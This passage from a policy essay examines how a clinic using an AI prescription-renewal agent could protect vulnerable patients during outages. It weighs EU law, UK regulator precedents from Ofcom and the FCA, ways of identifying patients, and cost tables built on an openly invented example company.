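The EU AI Act mentions vulnerable people but doesn't require a backup for them. Article 9 tells providers of high-risk systems to consider whether a system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess, before first use, which groups the system could affect and what they will do if the risks materialise. These deployers are public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Like Article 15, these duties don't apply before December 2027. Under them, a deployer might have to record that a patient who lives alone would suffer if the system stopped, but it wouldn't have to keep a clinician on duty for her.

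In its 2021 guidance, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes vulnerable customers as people whose circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm. It names four sources of vulnerability: health, life events, low resilience and low capability. Based on its surveys, the authority classes about half of British adults as potentially vulnerable by this broad standard.

That breadth suits its purpose of making banks write clearer letters and train their staff, but it would make a poor test for requiring standby staff. If half of the clinic company's routine patients counted as vulnerable, the company would need 20 seats and its net saving would fall to $70,000 a month. A test for backups should be narrower and cover only people who would come to harm if the service stopped.

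A right to reach a human removes the need to decide who is vulnerable, because anyone can use it. EU data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Since June 2026, an EU directive has also let people buying financial services online ask for a human when dealing with a chatbot. In the US, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would let callers transfer to a human agent in the country.

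Such rights help when an agent is working badly, but less when it has stopped, unless the person who answers can finish the task. They also become harder to honour as more people use them. In a total stop, the clinic company's eight clinicians can renew 40 prescriptions an hour, and urgent and vulnerable patients make 26 requests in that time. The clinicians then have time for about one in eight of the remaining patients. If more than that insist on a human, the queue will grow.

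### Finding the people who need it

The cheapest way to find vulnerable patients is to use existing records, but Virgin Media's register shows that these may contain little. A provider can also ask customers to identify themselves as vulnerable. Comms Council UK (2021), a trade body, advised its members that some customers would come forward, that the company would have to find others, and that each needed an individual assessment.

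People can only declare a need they know about. Ofcom's research suggested that 22 percent of people with cordless phones might not realise that these stop working in a power cut. Others know but would rather not say, perhaps because they dislike being called vulnerable or fear that a company will treat them differently. People may answer more honestly when asked about their circumstances, and a question such as "How soon could you collect your tablets?" is easier to answer and more useful than "Are you vulnerable?" The renewal agent already asks about side effects, so it could add this question at almost no cost.

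Privacy is a greater concern for situational vulnerability than for lasting vulnerability, since a clinic already holds its patients' diagnoses. A list of people who live alone and can't get to the door would help a burglar. The company could record only that a patient needs priority, not why. The phone company Vonage wanted a central register, which would spare people from declaring the same need to every firm. Ofcom declined to run one because it has no relationship with the customers. A single breach of such a register would also expose everyone on it.

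If anyone can opt in to priority, asking for it no longer labels a person as vulnerable. Ofcom comes close to this by expecting providers to offer a backup to anyone who asks, but it lets them charge customers they don't consider at risk. The charge discourages casual requests but also deters poor customers whom the provider has wrongly classed as not at risk.

The table compares these methods for the clinic company. It assumes that records alone identify half of the vulnerable renewals and that adding self-declaration raises this to two thirds. It also assumes that an opt-in reaches 90 percent but draws in patients who could wait, whose requests make up another 6 percent of all renewals. In the last row, the fixed-rule software described earlier gives a week's extension to anyone whose case is simple, at a cost of $20,000 a month. This works for half of the urgent and vulnerable renewals.

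| Method (invented example) | Vulnerable renewals covered | Seats | Net saving per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing records | 50% | 7 | $544,500 |
| Records plus self-declaration | 67% | 8 | $508,000 |
| Opt-in open to all | 90% | 10 | $435,000 |
| Full backup for everyone | 100% | 33 | −$404,500 |
| Week's extension for everyone, plus records and self-declaration | 83% | 4 | $634,000 |

The percentages are guesses, but the last row doesn't depend much on them. A simple backup for everyone works only for short stops, but it protects many vulnerable patients whom the company has never identified and leaves fewer cases for clinicians.

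### If a third go unidentified

In the second row, the company misses a third of its vulnerable patients. It still needs eight seats, because the load falls only from 5.2 to 4.8 and square-root staffing gives slightly more than seven. The company therefore pays for the same number of seats but protects only two thirds of these patients, a gap that an inspector who counted only seats would miss.

If the agent is completely down for one hour a month, the eighth seat costs about $6,700 for each vulnerable renewal it covers, assuming the company identifies everyone who is vulnerable, and about $10,000 if it misses a third of them. If the agent is down for 1 percent of the year, the figures are roughly $900 and $1,400.

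The missed patients may also be the ones who would suffer most. People who don't answer letters or fill in forms can be ill, confused or isolated, and Virgin Media disconnected customers for not responding. If a missed patient is twice as likely to come to harm as one on the list, the third who are missed account for half of the harm.

Universal standby would be an extravagant way to protect missed vulnerable patients. The other 25 seats cost $912,500 a month. During a one-hour total outage, they would serve about two of these patients, at roughly $500,000 each. Even if the agent were down for 1 percent of the year, the cost would be about $68,000 per patient.

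Looking harder for vulnerable patients is much cheaper. If each patient renews once a month, having a clinician spend two minutes a year checking each patient's circumstances would cost about $13,900 a month. With the agent down for 1 percent of the year, that comes to about $1,000 for each extra vulnerable renewal covered if the checks find every vulnerable patient, and about $2,000 if they find half. Both figures are in the same range as the cost of the seat.

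When the agent first stops, the eight clinicians also have time for 16 patients an hour who aren't on their lists, and only about two missed vulnerable patients an hour need help. But the woman who relies on her neighbour may not know that her renewal is waiting. A text message or automated call to everyone in the queue would alert many such patients, provided the system that sends it keeps working when the agent stops. The company should keep trying to reach those who don't reply, as Virgin Media now does with telecare customers instead of disconnecting them.

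### Customers whom deployers would rather avoid

A duty that costs more for some customers gives a firm a reason not to serve them. The Post Office, which had many older telephone customers, complained that the power-cut rule penalised it for its customer base. BT warned that the cost could discourage providers from supplying people who take only a landline. Such a customer might pay about £12 a month, so a backup costing £175 would use up nearly 15 months of that revenue.

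Ofcom refused to lower the standard for providers with more vulnerable customers, because lives were at stake and it thought companies had overestimated how many people would want a backup. The decision was right for customers' safety, but it left the incentive in place.

The clinic company would face the same temptation, since the extra seat uses up everything the agent saves on vulnerable patients. It could keep these patients out without refusing anyone, either by using a sign-up form that works only on a new smartphone or by closing the telephone line.

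The Post Office wanted the network to fund backups, so that the whole industry shared the cost. A regulator could do something similar for AI agents by charging every clinic that uses one a fee per renewal. It would then distribute the money according to how many vulnerable patients each clinic serves. At the invented company's costs, the fee would be about 37 cents. Clinics would have a reason to find vulnerable patients, but some would exaggerate how many they serve, so the regulator would have to audit their claims.
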